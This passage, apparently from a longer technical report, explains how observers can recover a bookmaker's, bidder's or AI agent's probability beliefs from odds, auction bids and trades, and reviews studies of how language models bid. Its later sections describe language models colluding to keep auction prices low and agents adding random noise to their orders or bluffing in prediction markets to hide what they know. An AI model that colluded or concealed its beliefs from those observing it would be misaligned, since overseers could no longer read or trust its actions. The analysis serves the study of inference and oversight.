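Suppose instead that 60% of the money goes on the favourite. The bookmaker can increase the head start until the favourite has only a 48% chance of overcoming it. If the bettors don't react, the bookmaker's average profit rises to 5.3%. The odds still look like those of an even bet, even though the bookmaker puts the favourite's chance at 48%.

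At these odds, a bettor needs to win 52.4% of the time to break even, so betting on the favourite is profitable if its chance of winning is above 52.4%, and betting on the underdog is profitable if the favourite's chance is below 47.6%. If the bookmaker offers only bets it doesn't expect to lose money on, its belief about the favourite must be between 47.6% and 52.4%. This interval is equivalent to the one between a bid and an ask.

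However, Dmochowski shows that a bookmaker can sometimes profit overall by offering odds that lose it money on one side of the bet. If 80% of the money is on a favourite that has a 46% chance, the bookmaker keeps 9.1% of all the money bet on average, even though someone who backs the underdog makes an average of about 3%. The bookmaker's losses to a few good bettors are small compared with its gains from everyone else.

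Levitt's calculation assumes that the share of money on each team has no connection with who wins. Dmochowski drops this assumption. If a winning bet earns b dollars for each dollar staked, and Q is the average share of money on the losing side, then the bookmaker's average profit for each dollar bet is

(1 + b)Q − b.

Dmochowski divides this profit into three parts. The first is the commission the bookmaker would earn from balanced bets. The second is proportional to the shading multiplied by the public's lean, meaning how much more money a team attracts than its price justifies. The third depends on whether bettors tend to put more money on the teams that go on to lose. A bookmaker that doesn't shade gains nothing from the lean by itself, so lopsided betting isn't evidence of distorted prices.

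Dmochowski tested this on 1,139 baseball games. Across all games, home teams attracted 56.4% of the money when bets on them lost and 50.6% when those bets won, but the difference disappeared when Dmochowski looked separately at games with home favourites and away favourites. The overall difference arose because home favourites attracted more money and bets on them lost slightly more often.

The share of money on favourites was 24 to 30 points higher than their prices implied, so shading would have been very profitable. But the bookmaker's estimated profit was 5.20% of the money bet, compared with 4.39% from commission alone, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Dmochowski calculates that the bookmaker shaded prices by at most 3.7 points towards the side the public preferred.

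This is some evidence against large distortions in this market, but it doesn't rule out a distortion of two or three points. It's also only an indirect test of whether the bookmaker's quotes reflect its beliefs, because Dmochowski measures shading against how often teams won.

Customers differ in how closely they compare prices as well as in their biases. Whelan and Hegarty (2026), in *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets*, argue that bookmakers, like other profit-seeking firms, set odds according to how sensitive their customers are to price. *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* reports that larger operators offer different prices to people with different betting habits. A bookmaker with a single estimate of an outcome's probability could therefore offer two customers different odds on it.

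### From a bookmaker's odds to its probabilities

An observer who has only the odds must assume something about how the bookmaker spreads its margin over the outcomes. Suppose a bookmaker charges $0.75 for a bet that returns $1 if the favourite wins a tennis match, and $0.30 for a bet that returns $1 if the opponent wins. These prices are the inverse odds, and they are also the bookmaker's ask quotes. They add up to 1.05, so they can't both be probabilities.

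The usual method divides each price by the total, which gives 0.714 and 0.286. This is exactly right for bookmakers who are indifferent to risk and face free competition. *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market* (Whelan, 2023) shows that they set each price above the outcome's probability by the same percentage.

Real bookmakers don't seem to do this. Bets on unlikely winners tend to lose a larger share of the stake than bets on favourites, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. Whelan found it in 56,004 professional tennis matches played between 2011 and June 2022, and losses were particularly large on extreme longshots. Whelan also found that on Betfair, a betting exchange where people post offers to one another, longshot bets made during matches lost heavily even for the people who had posted the offers.

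In the early 1990s, the economist Hyun Song Shin explained the bias as a defence against insiders. Suppose a share z of the money comes from people who know the winner, and everyone else bets on each outcome in proportion to its probability. If outcome i has probability p_i and inverse odds o_i, the bookmaker's average payout for each dollar bet is the sum over all outcomes of

p_i × (z + (1 − z)p_i)/o_i.

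The term in brackets is the share of money on outcome i when it wins. If the inverse odds must add up to a fixed total, the bookmaker pays out least by making each o_i proportional to the square root of zp_i + (1 − z)p_i². With no insiders, o_i is proportional to the probability. With insiders, the price of a longshot rises by a larger percentage than the price of a favourite, because an insider who backs a winning longshot collects much more for each dollar staked.

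An observer can run this backwards. If B is the sum of the inverse odds, then

p_i = [√(z² + 4(1 − z)o_i²/B) − z] / [2(1 − z)].

The observer doesn't know z, but can try different values until the probabilities add up to 1. In the tennis example, this happens when z is 5.1%, which gives probabilities of 0.725 and 0.275.

With only two outcomes, Shin's method gives the same answer as simply subtracting half of the excess, here 0.025, from each price. When the bookmaker sells a bet on the opponent at $0.30, that is equivalent to buying a contract on the favourite at $0.70, so the favourite's 0.725 is also the midpoint between the bookmaker's implied bid of $0.70 and its ask of $0.75.

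The estimate of z is less trustworthy than the probabilities. The formula assumes that, on average, the bookmaker pays out everything it takes in, so it attributes the whole margin to insiders, but part of a real bookmaker's margin covers staff, advertising and profit.

Whelan also doubts that the model suits modern online betting, where many bookmakers compete and much of the money is on famous teams that everyone can study. Whelan's alternative has no insiders, only bettors who disagree about the chances but are right on average. Suppose the favourite has an 80% chance, bettors' estimates are spread evenly from 70% to 90%, and the bookmaker needs a 5% margin. Only people who put the chance above 84.2% will back the favourite, while everyone who puts it below 78.9% will back the longshot. About 44% of potential bettors choose the longshot and 29% choose the favourite. A bookmaker that dislikes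 risk will therefore offer worse odds on the longshot.

Shin's and Whelan's bookmakers can produce similar odds for different reasons, so we can't tell from the bias which rule to invert. The implied probability also depends on other details. For example, if competition forced a bookmaker to break even separately on each outcome, but its customers behaved as Shin assumes, the tennis odds would imply a probability of 0.737 for the favourite.

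The power method raises every inverse odds value to the same power, chosen so that the results add up to 1. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) proposes lowering each inverse odds value by the same number of standard errors, on the theory that bookmakers want to be equally confident of making a profit on every outcome.

| Method | Assumption | Favourite's probability |
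|---|---|---|
| Simple rescaling | Every bet has the same average percentage loss | 0.714 |
| Shin's method | A few insiders account for the whole margin | 0.725 |
| Averaging the log-odds of the bid and ask quotes | Uninformed traders buy and sell equally often, and each side breaks even | 0.726 |
| Power method | Each probability is the inverse odds raised to a common power | 0.731 |
| Goto and colleagues' method | The bookmaker is equally confident of profit on each outcome | 0.731 |
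| Shin's bettors with stricter competition | Each outcome breaks even separately | 0.737 |

All six answers lie between the implied bid and ask quotes, so with a 5% margin the choice of method can change the estimate by at most five percentage points. For an outcome at long odds, a difference of one or two points could still be a large fraction of the probability.

### Tests against match results

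Researchers have mostly compared these methods by how well they predict who wins. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (Egidi, Pauli and Torelli, 2018) cites several earlier studies in which Shin's method beat simple rescaling. One of them, Štrumbelj (2014), also found that Shin's method beat regressions fitted to past odds and results.

Goto and colleagues ran a much larger test on 90,014 football matches from the 2012 to 2024 seasons, with odds from five bookmakers. They scored each method by its log loss, the average of the same −log penalty used to train the unweighted pneumonia classifiers. Simple rescaling did worst at all five bookmakers. Their own method was significantly better than all the others at most bookmakers, but the power method beat it at Bet365 and William Hill, as did one version of Shin's method at Bet365.

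The differences were tiny. The largest improvement over rescaling was at the bookmaker Interwetten, where the log loss fell from 1.00575 to 1.00449, equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual result from 36.58% to 36.62%. This might matter to a professional gambler, but the test is weak evidence for any one theory of how bookmakers set prices.

Goto and colleagues argue that their data are evidence against Shin's theory. They take the theory to imply that a bookmaker facing fewer insiders should have a smaller margin and less accurate odds, but they found no significant relationship between margins and accuracy. Their argument seems weak, because the bookmaker in Shin's model already knows the probabilities and doesn't need insiders to make its odds accurate.

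Rescaling predicted about the right number of draws at every bookmaker, while the methods that correct for the favourite-longshot bias often predicted too few. These methods treat draws as longshots, because draws are fairly unlikely, and lower their probabilities. Goto and colleagues suspect that bookmakers shade the odds on a draw less than the odds on an unlikely win. If so, applying a single correction to all three outcomes would distort some of the probabilities.

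All of these tests measure accuracy, and the most accurate conversion may not recover what the bookmaker believes. Suppose the tennis bookmaker thinks the favourite has a 71.4% chance and multiplies both players' probabilities by 1.05, but such favourites actually win 73.1% of the time. The power method would score better than rescaling because it would correct the bookmaker's mistake, but only rescaling would recover the bookmaker's estimate of 71.4%.

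To test which method recovers a price-setter's forecasts from its quotes, a researcher needs the forecasts themselves. Bookmakers have little reason to publish theirs, but if an AI market maker has a separate forecasting step, its developer could record each forecast before the pricing rule changes it and compare it with each method's estimate.

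## Recovering a valuation from auction bids

Inference methods are easier to check in auctions than in betting markets, because researchers can run an auction in a laboratory and tell each bidder what the item is worth to it. They can then try to recover those valuations from the bids alone.

In a first-price auction, each buyer submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. A lower bid increases the profit from winning but makes winning less likely.

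Let v be the buyer's valuation, b its bid and H(b) the chance that b beats every rival bid. A buyer that cares only about average profit chooses b to maximise

(v − b) × H(b).

If it raises its bid slightly, it pays more in every auction it would have won anyway, at an average cost of H(b) per extra dollar. It also wins a few more auctions, each worth v − b, at a rate of h(b), the slope of H. At the best bid the cost equals the gain, so

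v = b + H(b)/h(b).

### Inverting a first-price bid

In 2000, Emmanuel Guerre, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong showed how to apply this formula to a record of past bids. Suppose there are n bidders, and each of the n − 1 rivals independently bids less than b with probability G(b). Then H(b) is G(b) multiplied by itself n − 1 times. If g(b) is the density of bids at b, the formula becomes

v = b + G(b)/((n − 1)g(b)).

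An observer can estimate G(b) from the share of past bids below b, and g(b) from how closely bids cluster around b. The observer doesn't need to solve a differential equation to find how bidders should behave in equilibrium. *Empirical Models of Auctions* (Athey and Haile, 2006) explains that this is because each bidder in equilibrium responds as well as possible to the others, and the observer can often see the bids each bidder was responding to.

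Suppose there are three bidders, whose valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. In equilibrium each bids two-thirds of its valuation, so the bids are spread evenly between 0 and 2/3. For a bid of 0.40, G is 0.60 and g is 1.5. The formula adds 0.60/(2 × 1.5), or 0.20, to the bid, which gives a valuation of 0.60. A bidder with this valuation does best by bidding 0.40, which wins 36% of the time and earns 0.072 on average. A bid of 0.35 would earn about 0.069, and a bid of 0.45 about 0.068.

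If the item is an event contract, a risk-neutral agent that bids $0.40 in this auction therefore believes the event is 60% likely.

### Cautious bidders

A risk-averse bidder gives up some profit for a better chance of winning. Suppose it values a profit of x at x^θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. It then maximises (v − b)^θ × H(b), and the inversion becomes

v = b + θ × G(b)/((n − 1)g(b)).

With θ = 0.5, the same bid of 0.40 implies a valuation of 0.50 instead of 0.60. We can't tell from the bids which is right, because bids spread evenly from 0 to 2/3 fit both risk-neutral bidders with valuations up to 1 and cautious bidders with θ = 0.5 and valuations up to 0.83. The same kind of problem arises when separating an agent's beliefs from the value of money to it.

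Auctions with different numbers of bidders can help separate a bidder's valuation from its caution. If six bidders take part instead of three, the risk-neutral bidder with a valuation of 0.60 will raise its bid from 0.40 to 0.50, while the cautious bidder with a valuation of 0.50 will raise its bid only to 0.45. This comparison works if the valuations don't depend on the number of bidders.

The winner of an auction for an event contract still doesn't know what it will pay, so a cautious agent's valuation may be below the probability the agent assigns to the event. An observer who recovered that valuation exactly would then still underestimate the agent's belief.

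### When rivals' information matters

The formula also assumes private values, meaning that a bidder would not change its own valuation if it learned its rivals' information. This assumption fails for items with common values, such as event contracts. An event contract pays every holder the same amount, and each rival's forecast is evidence about the event.

Suppose three agents each give an event a 50% chance, and each then sees independent evidence that moves its belief to some x between 0 and 1. The density of x is 2x if the event will happen and 2(1 − x) if it won't. An agent whose belief is 80% wins the auction only if both rivals were less optimistic. By Bayes' rule, winning should lower its estimate to 64%. A bidder that ignores this will tend to overpay, which economists call the winner's curse.

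An observer who inverts the bid, and correctly allows for the correlation between the agents' bids, will recover 91% rather than 80% or 64%. A slightly higher bid changes the result only when the strongest rival has bid almost the same amount, so the agent chooses its bid with that case in mind. In equilibrium, a rival with the same bid also has a belief of 80%, while the third agent's belief is lower. Combining this evidence with the agent's own would put the probability of the event at 91%. If the agent's belief had been 60%, the observer would have recovered 49%.

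It's hard to tell from bids alone whether bidders have common or private values. In the 1990s, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Quang Vuong showed that if the number of bidders is fixed, correlated private values can produce any pattern of bids that common values can.

Varying the number of bidders lets an observer distinguish private values from common values. As the number of bidders grows, the recovered valuations should stay the same if values are private but fall if they are common, because winning against five rivals suggests a lower value than winning against two. In the example, the agent with a belief of 80% would appear to have a valuation of 91% in an auction with three bidders, but only 76% in one with six. This test can mislead if the most valuable items also attract the most bidders.

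Athey and Haile describe a study that applied this idea to US timber auctions. Its preliminary results suggested that common values may not matter for some types of contract. Another study compared bids for oil leases with what the oil turned out to be worth, and found that bidders allowed for the winner's curse. Event contracts offer a similar check, because everyone eventually learns whether the event happened.

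### A test with known valuations

In *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, Bajari and Hortacsu (2003) tested the inversion on bids from an earlier experiment by Douglas Dyer, John Kagel and Dan Levin. Eighteen MBA students had bid in a series of first-price auctions, with valuations drawn uniformly from $0 to $30. In each auction, each student submitted one bid to use if there were three bidders and another if there were six.

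Bajari and Hortacsu tried to recover the valuations under four models of how the students behaved. The first was the standard model with risk-neutral bidders. One version of it assumed that all the students bid alike, and another estimated a separate pattern of bids for each student. The second model added risk aversion, with θ set to 0.5. In the third, students made random errors, but costly errors were less common. In the fourth, students responded only to the bids they had seen so far.

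The table gives the average gap between the estimated and true shares of valuations below a given amount, in percentage points.

| Model | Three bidders | Six bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, all bidders alike | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| Risk-neutral, bidders differ | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Risk-averse, θ set to 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Random errors | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Learning from past bids | 13.2 | 5.0 |

The risk-averse model had the smallest errors in both cases, but only because Bajari and Hortacsu took the value of θ from other auction experiments. When they estimated risk aversion from the bids, the results were implausible for two of the three groups of students. They therefore leaned towards the risk-neutral model in which bidders differ.

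The simplest version did badly with three bidders because the students bid roughly 81% of their valuations, compared with 67% in the risk-neutral equilibrium. The formula assumed equilibrium bids, so it overestimated the students' valuations. It placed many between $30 and $40, although no student had one above $30. With six bidders, the students bid about 87% of their valuations, much closer to the equilibrium figure of 83%.

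Risk aversion doesn't fully explain this pattern, because no single value of θ fits both auction sizes. Bids at 81% of valuation with three bidders imply a θ of about 0.5, but bids at 87% with six bidders imply about 0.75. Bajari and Hortacsu suggest that some students may have enjoyed winning. For one student, the estimated valuations were about 23% too high with either number of bidders, even in the model that allowed for differences.

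The model of random errors did poorly partly because many mistakes cost bidders almost nothing. A student with a low valuation will probably lose the auction whatever they bid, so many different bids are about equally good, and it is hard to infer the valuation from the bid.

Bidders may also not know how their rivals bid. *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty* (Kasberger, 2022) assumes that they know only the average winning bid and the lowest and highest bids a rival might make. They choose the bid that limits the profit they could miss out on in the worst case. An observer can invert this rule too, using only the same three statistics. Kasberger applied the model to Californian highway contracts, where firms compete to offer the lowest price. When the number of bidders changed, the model predicted bids at least as well as Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong's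 method. But nobody outside the firms knew their true costs, so it's unclear which method recovered them better.

### Inferring a valuation from regret

Advertisers on search engines bid in a long sequence of auctions and may keep changing their bids, so it's often unrealistic to assume that they have reached an equilibrium. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) assume only that, over many auctions, a bidder learns to do almost as well as it would have done by always making the single bid that was best in hindsight. The amount by which it falls short is its regret. An observer can calculate the regret each possible valuation implies and choose the valuation that makes it smallest.

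Suppose an agent enters ten first-price auctions for similar event contracts. The highest rival bid is $0.30 in four auctions, $0.39 in two, $0.49 in two and $0.59 in two. The agent bids $0.40 in half of the auctions of each kind and $0.50 in the other half. It wins seven auctions and pays $3.20, so its profit is 7v − 3.20.

Bidding $0.40 every time would have won the agent six auctions for a total of $2.40, and bidding $0.50 every time would have won it eight for $4.00. With a valuation of $0.80, both strategies would have earned $2.40, the same as the agent's actual bids, and no other fixed bid would have earned more, so the agent has no regret at that valuation. With a valuation of $0.70, it would have earned 10 cents more by always bidding $0.40, and with a valuation of $0.90, 10 cents more by always bidding $0.50.

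The observer's best estimate of the agent's belief is therefore 80%. But if the agent's total regret might be as high as 10 cents, its belief could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, puts the general rule in a simple form. For any alternative bid, let Δx be the bidder's actual share of wins minus the share it would have won with the alternative. Let Δp be the same difference in its average payment. If its regret per auction is at most r, then

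vΔx − Δp ≥ −r.

Each alternative bid rules out some combinations of valuation and regret. The observer picks the remaining combination with the least regret. To do this, the observer must know what would have happened under each alternative bid, which usually means seeing the rivals' bids.

The method also assumes that the valuation stays constant. This may be reasonable for an advertiser that earns a steady profit from each click, but an agent's probability for an event can change with every piece of news. An observer would therefore need a period with many auctions and little news.

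Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to Microsoft's search advertising auctions and found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their estimated valuations. Some bids had almost no regret, but most had enough to suggest that the advertisers were still learning. Microsoft didn't know the advertisers' true valuations, so the study couldn't show whether the estimates were right.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2018) could check their estimates of players' valuations because they had assigned the valuations themselves. They ran 24 sessions with 120 people, five per session. In each session, the players competed for five advertising positions in 1,500 auctions, held once a second for 25 minutes. Each player's valuation was 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click. Nisan and Noti used only the second half of each session for their estimates,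 to give the players time to learn.

Half of the sessions used a payment rule called VCG, under which bidding one's true valuation is always best. In those sessions, the regret method's typical error was 23.4% of the true valuation, the same as from averaging each player's bids. The other sessions used a rule closer to that of real search engines, under which each winner pays just enough to keep its position. There the regret method's error was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two methods that assume equilibrium. Only the difference between 25.5% and 30.6% was statistically significant.

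In the VCG sessions, the typical error in the estimated valuation was about 13% for players with the highest valuation and about 40% for those with the lowest. The lowest-value players bid too much, which made their valuations look higher than they were. Under the other payment rule, the method overestimated these players' valuations by 37% on average. Nisan and Noti suggest that they were frustrated by repeatedly getting the worst positions and kept trying to win better ones. The lowest-value players lost more than half of the profit they could have made with the best fixed bid, while the highest-value players lost less than 6%.

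Nisan and Noti reduced the errors by averaging over all possible valuations, giving more weight to those that implied less regret. An observer could do this without knowing any true valuations.

If AI agents made the same mistakes as the low-value players, regret-based estimates would be least reliable for an agent that thought an event much less likely than its rivals did. The method would tend to overestimate the probability that agent assigned to the event.

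### How language models bid

An AI agent might fit these assumptions better than a person, since it need not find losing frustrating and its developer can tell it to maximise profit. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave five language models this instruction and had them bid in three-bidder auctions. The table comes from the September 2026 version of the study and covers only private values. It shows how far bids were from equilibrium on average, as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid, and whether most errors were overbids or underbids. In the second-price auctions, the winner paid the second-highest bid, so the best strategy was to bid one's valuation.

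| Bidder | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8%, too high | 5.6%, too high |
| GPT-4o | 27.6%, too high | 8.7%, too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1%, too high | 9.7%, too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1%, too high | 3.0%, too low |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2%, too low | 54.9%, too low |

The figures for people are rougher than the others, because Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from the summary statistics of older experiments.

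GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash shaded their first-price bids too little, much as people do. An observer who inverted their bids would therefore overestimate their valuations. For example, a model with a valuation of 0.60 that bid 27% too much would bid about 0.51 instead of 0.40, and the inversion would return 0.76. For Llama-3-8B, the inversion would usually underestimate the valuation.

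In a second-price auction, an observer could take the bid as the bidder's valuation. For GPT-4o and Gemini, this estimate would usually be too low. People tend to bid more than their valuations, so a correction based on human bidders would lower the estimates for these models even further.

A correction based on the same model might not work either, because small changes in wording affect its bids. Shah and colleagues described the second-price auction to some models as one in which the price rises and each bid is the price at which the bidder drops out. The rules were otherwise the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from bidding slightly too much on average to bidding slightly too little. GPT-4o's underbidding fell by about half, while Gemini's nearly doubled.

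In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) compared sealed second-price bids with an auction in which the price rose and the model decided at each step whether to stay in. Valuations ranged from $0 to $49. In the sealed auctions, four models underbid by an average of between $0.50 and $5.30. In the rising-price auctions, they dropped out only $0.10 to $1.20 too early. The average error of Gemma 3 27B, the worst of the four in the sealed auctions, fell from $5.30 to $0.30. Setting out the possible payoffs in the prompt also reduced errors, while asking models to think about their opponents' beliefs increased them overall.

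Most of these models are old or small, and Zhu and colleagues chose theirs partly because those models still made mistakes. They report that more capable models already bid close to their true valuations. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model released in 2025, was the strongest in Shah and colleagues' main tests. Its private-value bids were almost exactly at equilibrium, so an observer could recover its valuations from them with very little error.

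GPT-5-mini did much worse in common-value auctions. Its deviation, on a measure based on profits, was 30% in first-price auctions and 15% in second-price ones. It was still more accurate than the other four models, but all five suffered more from the winner's curse in first-price auctions, as people do. This matters for event contracts because bidders have reason to learn from one another's forecasts. If an agent overbids because it ignores what it could infer from winning, an observer who assumes that it bids optimally will overestimate its confidence.

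Advertising platforms show some bidding agents the estimated chance of winning at each price, so these agents don't need to predict their rivals' behaviour. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six small reasoning models a valuation and a list of five or seven bids, each with its chance of winning. The models had to choose the bid with the highest expected profit. Some lists used prices from old eBay auctions of watches, game consoles and handheld computers, and others came from a simulated advertising market.

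When an agent chooses its bid from a list, an observer can infer only a range for its valuation. Suppose an agent in the earlier three-bidder auction can bid 0.30, 0.40 or 0.50, which would win 20%, 36% or 56% of the time. If it correctly chooses 0.40, its valuation must be between about 0.53 and 0.68. But if its valuation is 0.60 and it mistakenly chooses 0.50, an observer will conclude that its valuation is at least 0.68.

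Khaleti and colleagues found that wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the list. The models sometimes chose it even after their own written calculations had ranked another bid first. Much of the problem came from cutting their reasoning short. When five of the models could reason for up to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) on the eBay lists, their improvement over answering without reasoning was 91% to 100% of what a perfect calculator would have achieved. An observer therefore needs to know how long an agent could reason as well as what its instructions were.

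It's less clear whether language models learn the way regret-based inference assumes. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that models often had low regret in repeated decisions and games, but that GPT-4 failed in some simple cases. Shah and colleagues found no meaningful learning when they let models see the results of earlier sealed-bid auctions.

A model that bids well from the start will have low regret even if it learns nothing. But the regret method won't correct for a mistake that the model keeps making. Suppose a model always bids 0.51 when it should bid 0.40. The valuation with the least regret is the one for which 0.51 would be the best bid, so the method gives the same wrong answer as the ordinary inversion.

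Both methods can also fail if agents learn to avoid competing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) tests language models in repeated first-price auctions between two bidders with the same valuation, where simpler learning algorithms had already been shown to collude. If the bidders met only once, each would bid its full valuation. Suppose that over repeated auctions, two bidders that value an item at $1 settle on bids tightly clustered around $0.30. The inversion adds almost nothing to these bids, so the observer concludes that each bidder values the item at about $0.30. The regret method gives a similar answer, because a bidder with a valuation of $1 could have earned far more by always bidding $0.31.

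## Agents that trade or bargain so as to conceal what they know

An agent's actions reveal its belief only if it would have acted differently with a different belief. Two bidders who each bid about $0.30 to keep an auction price low hide their beliefs as a side effect. An agent may also hide its belief deliberately, because other traders can profit from what its orders reveal.

### An order that reveals the estimate

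*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a trader who knows what an asset is worth and wants to profit from that knowledge without moving the price too much. Other traders, called noise traders, buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the total of all orders, and they set the price at the asset's expected value given that total.

Let v be the trader's estimate, p₀ the starting price and x the number of shares it orders. If the market makers raise the price by λ for each share, the trader expects a profit of

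x(v − p₀ − λx),

which is largest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The market makers choose λ knowing that the trader behaves like this. In equilibrium, the order is

x = β(v − p₀), with β = σ_u/σ_v and λ = 1/(2β),

where σ_u is the standard deviation of the noise traders' total order and σ_v is the standard deviation of v around the starting price. Kyle's trader knows the value exactly, but the same rule works for a risk-neutral agent with an imperfect estimate.

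Suppose a share trades at $50, σ_v is $5 and σ_u is 1,000 shares. The agent then orders 200 shares for each dollar by which its estimate exceeds the price. If it thinks the share is worth $53, it buys 600. Anyone who sees that order can recover the estimate exactly by dividing 600 by 200 and adding the result to $50.

The market makers can't calculate the agent's estimate from its order because they see that order mixed with everyone else's. On average, the agent's purchase of 600 shares raises the price by only $1.50, half the gap between the original price and the agent's estimate.

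An agent that can trade many times will spread out its purchases so that its information enters the price gradually. Vives (2009), in *Information and Learning in Markets*, explains that the agent still has no reason to trade at random as long as nobody sees its individual orders. Randomizing would only move each order away from its most profitable size.

### Adding random trades

Managers and large shareholders of US companies must report their trades in the company's stock. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) adds this requirement to Kyle's model. An agent that trades from an identifiable account on a public blockchain is in a similar position.

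Suppose there are two rounds of trading, and the agent must disclose its first order before the second round. If it followed the rule of 200 shares per dollar, everyone would see that it had bought 600 shares and conclude that its estimate was $53. The market makers would raise the price to $53 and stop adjusting it in response to orders, because they would think the agent had no private information left.

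But then the agent could do better by buying only 400 shares in the first round. In the model, the market makers would conclude that its estimate was $52 and sell it any number of shares at that price, giving the agent an expected profit of $1 per share. The same problem arises with any predictable rule that gives each estimate its own order size, because the agent would want to break the rule as soon as others relied on it.

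Gong and Liu (2011), in *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition*, work through the two-round case. The agent will choose its first order partly at random only if every order size gives it the same expected profit over both rounds. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the effect of each share on the price in the two rounds, and let γ be the effect of each share in the disclosed order. The agent's expected profit is

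x(v − p₀ − λ₁x) + (v − p₀ − γx)²/(4λ₂).

The second term is what the agent can earn from the gap that remains after disclosure. The total is the same for every x only if λ₁ and λ₂ both equal γ/2, so the market makers must react twice as strongly to the agent's order on its own as to the same order mixed with the noise traders' orders. This makes sense for them only if the agent's orders have the same variance as the noise traders' orders.

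In equilibrium, random noise accounts for half of the variance of the agent's first order, and the agent adds no noise in the second round. In the example, the agent's first order is 141 shares for each dollar of difference between its estimate and the market price, plus a random number with a standard deviation of 707 shares. With an estimate of $53, it buys 424 shares on average, but about 27% of the time the noise makes it sell even though it thinks the shares are underpriced.

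An observer who sees the agent buy 1,000 shares and ignores the noise will divide by 141 and infer that the agent's estimate is about $57. With the noise taken into account, the expected value of the estimate is $53.54, and there is a 95% chance that the estimate is between about $46.60 and $60.50. Before the order, that range was $40.20 to $59.80, so the observer has learned something, but much less than the division by 141 suggests.

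Gong and Liu's formulas imply that having to disclose still lowers the agent's expected profit over the two rounds by 19%. They also imply that the first round removes half of the variance in other people's estimates of the share's value, compared with 31% without disclosure.

With T rounds, the share of noise in the variance of the agent's order in round t is

(T − t)/(T − t + 1).

In a market with ten rounds, noise makes up 90% of the first order's variance, half of the ninth's and none of the tenth's. The agent has no reason to protect its information after the last trade, so the tenth order reveals its estimate exactly. An observer can therefore learn the most from the trades an agent makes just before its information becomes public.

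### When an agent has less reason to hide

The insider in Huddart and colleagues' model learns everything before the first round, but many agents keep receiving new information. In *Kyle Meets Friedman*, Yan, Yang and colleagues compare such an agent to someone deciding how much of their income to save. An agent that expects to learn little later will hide some of today's information so that it can use it later, while one that expects to learn a lot will use everything it has now.

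If 70% of the agent's information arrives before the first of two rounds and 30% arrives between them, the noise it adds makes up 29% of the first order's variance. If at least half arrives between the rounds, the agent adds no noise. A weather-trading agent that expects a much better forecast tonight may therefore have no reason to disguise what it learned from this morning's. An agent hides more when it is uncertain how much it will learn.

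Yan and colleagues also show that the agent would add the same amount of noise if it could commit to a trading algorithm in advance. A developer could therefore program the noise into the agent, record each random number, and subtract the noise from any order to recover the agent's estimate. Outsiders who saw only the order could not do this.

Other traders may get only a rough idea of what an agent has bought. Yang and Zhu (2020), in *Back-Running*, find that investors randomise their orders only if other traders' signals about those orders are accurate enough. As a result, traders who get better at reading an investor's orders can end up worse off. An observer faces the same risk if the agent can find out how well the observer reads its trades.

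Competition also affects how much an agent can hide. Vives describes models in which several traders all know the asset's value. Each tries to trade before the others, so their information reaches the price much faster than if only one trader had it. But if each trader knows something different, they may trade cautiously and wait for the others to reveal their information.

### Bluffing in prediction markets

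Some prediction markets use an automated market maker, a program that always offers a price. In a design by the economist Robin Hanson, a trader who moves the price of an event contract from q to r receives

b log(r/q) if the event happens, and b log((1 − r)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't,

where a negative amount is a loss and b sets the size of the stakes. This is a proper scoring rule. A risk-neutral agent that will trade only once does best by moving the price to its own probability, so an observer can read its belief directly from the new price.

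"Gaming Prediction Markets" (Yiling Chen and co-authors, 2010) examines whether traders are still truthful when they can trade again later. The answer depends on how their information is related. If their signals are independent given the outcome, as when each has a separate noisy forecast of the same event, the only equilibrium in a market with a fixed number of rounds is for everyone to trade truthfully as soon as they can. If the signals are instead independent without conditioning on the outcome, truthful trading isn't an equilibrium.

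For example, suppose a hot day has a 50% chance, b is $100, and two agents each have a forecast that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Agent A trades first, then agent B, then A again. If A forecasts a hot day, moving the price to 80% earns it $19 on average. If A instead moves the price to 20% to mislead B, it loses $64 on average. Correcting the price after B trades earns back only $56, so the bluff loses $8 overall.

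Now suppose the contract is on a merger that two regulators must review. Each regulator has a 50% chance of approving it, independently of the other. The merger has a 90% chance of going ahead if both approve and a 10% chance otherwise, so the price starts at 30%. A knows the first regulator will object, and B knows what the second will decide.

If A truthfully moves the price to 10%, it earns $12 on average. If A instead moves the price to 50%, as though the first regulator were going to approve, it loses $25 on average. But if the second regulator is going to approve, B will then push the price to 90%, and A can earn an average of $176 by moving it back to 10%. There is a 50% chance of this, so the bluff earns A $63 on average.

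The two weather forecasts partly duplicate each other, so A's information is most valuable before B trades. In the merger example, A's information becomes more valuable if B pushes the price in the wrong direction.

Constant bluffing isn't an equilibrium either, because B would stop trusting A's first trade. Chen and co-authors showed that in a market with unlimited rounds and this kind of information, no equilibrium reveals everything the traders know within a finite time. They suggested reducing the reward for bluffing by making later trades pay less.

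### One action for many beliefs

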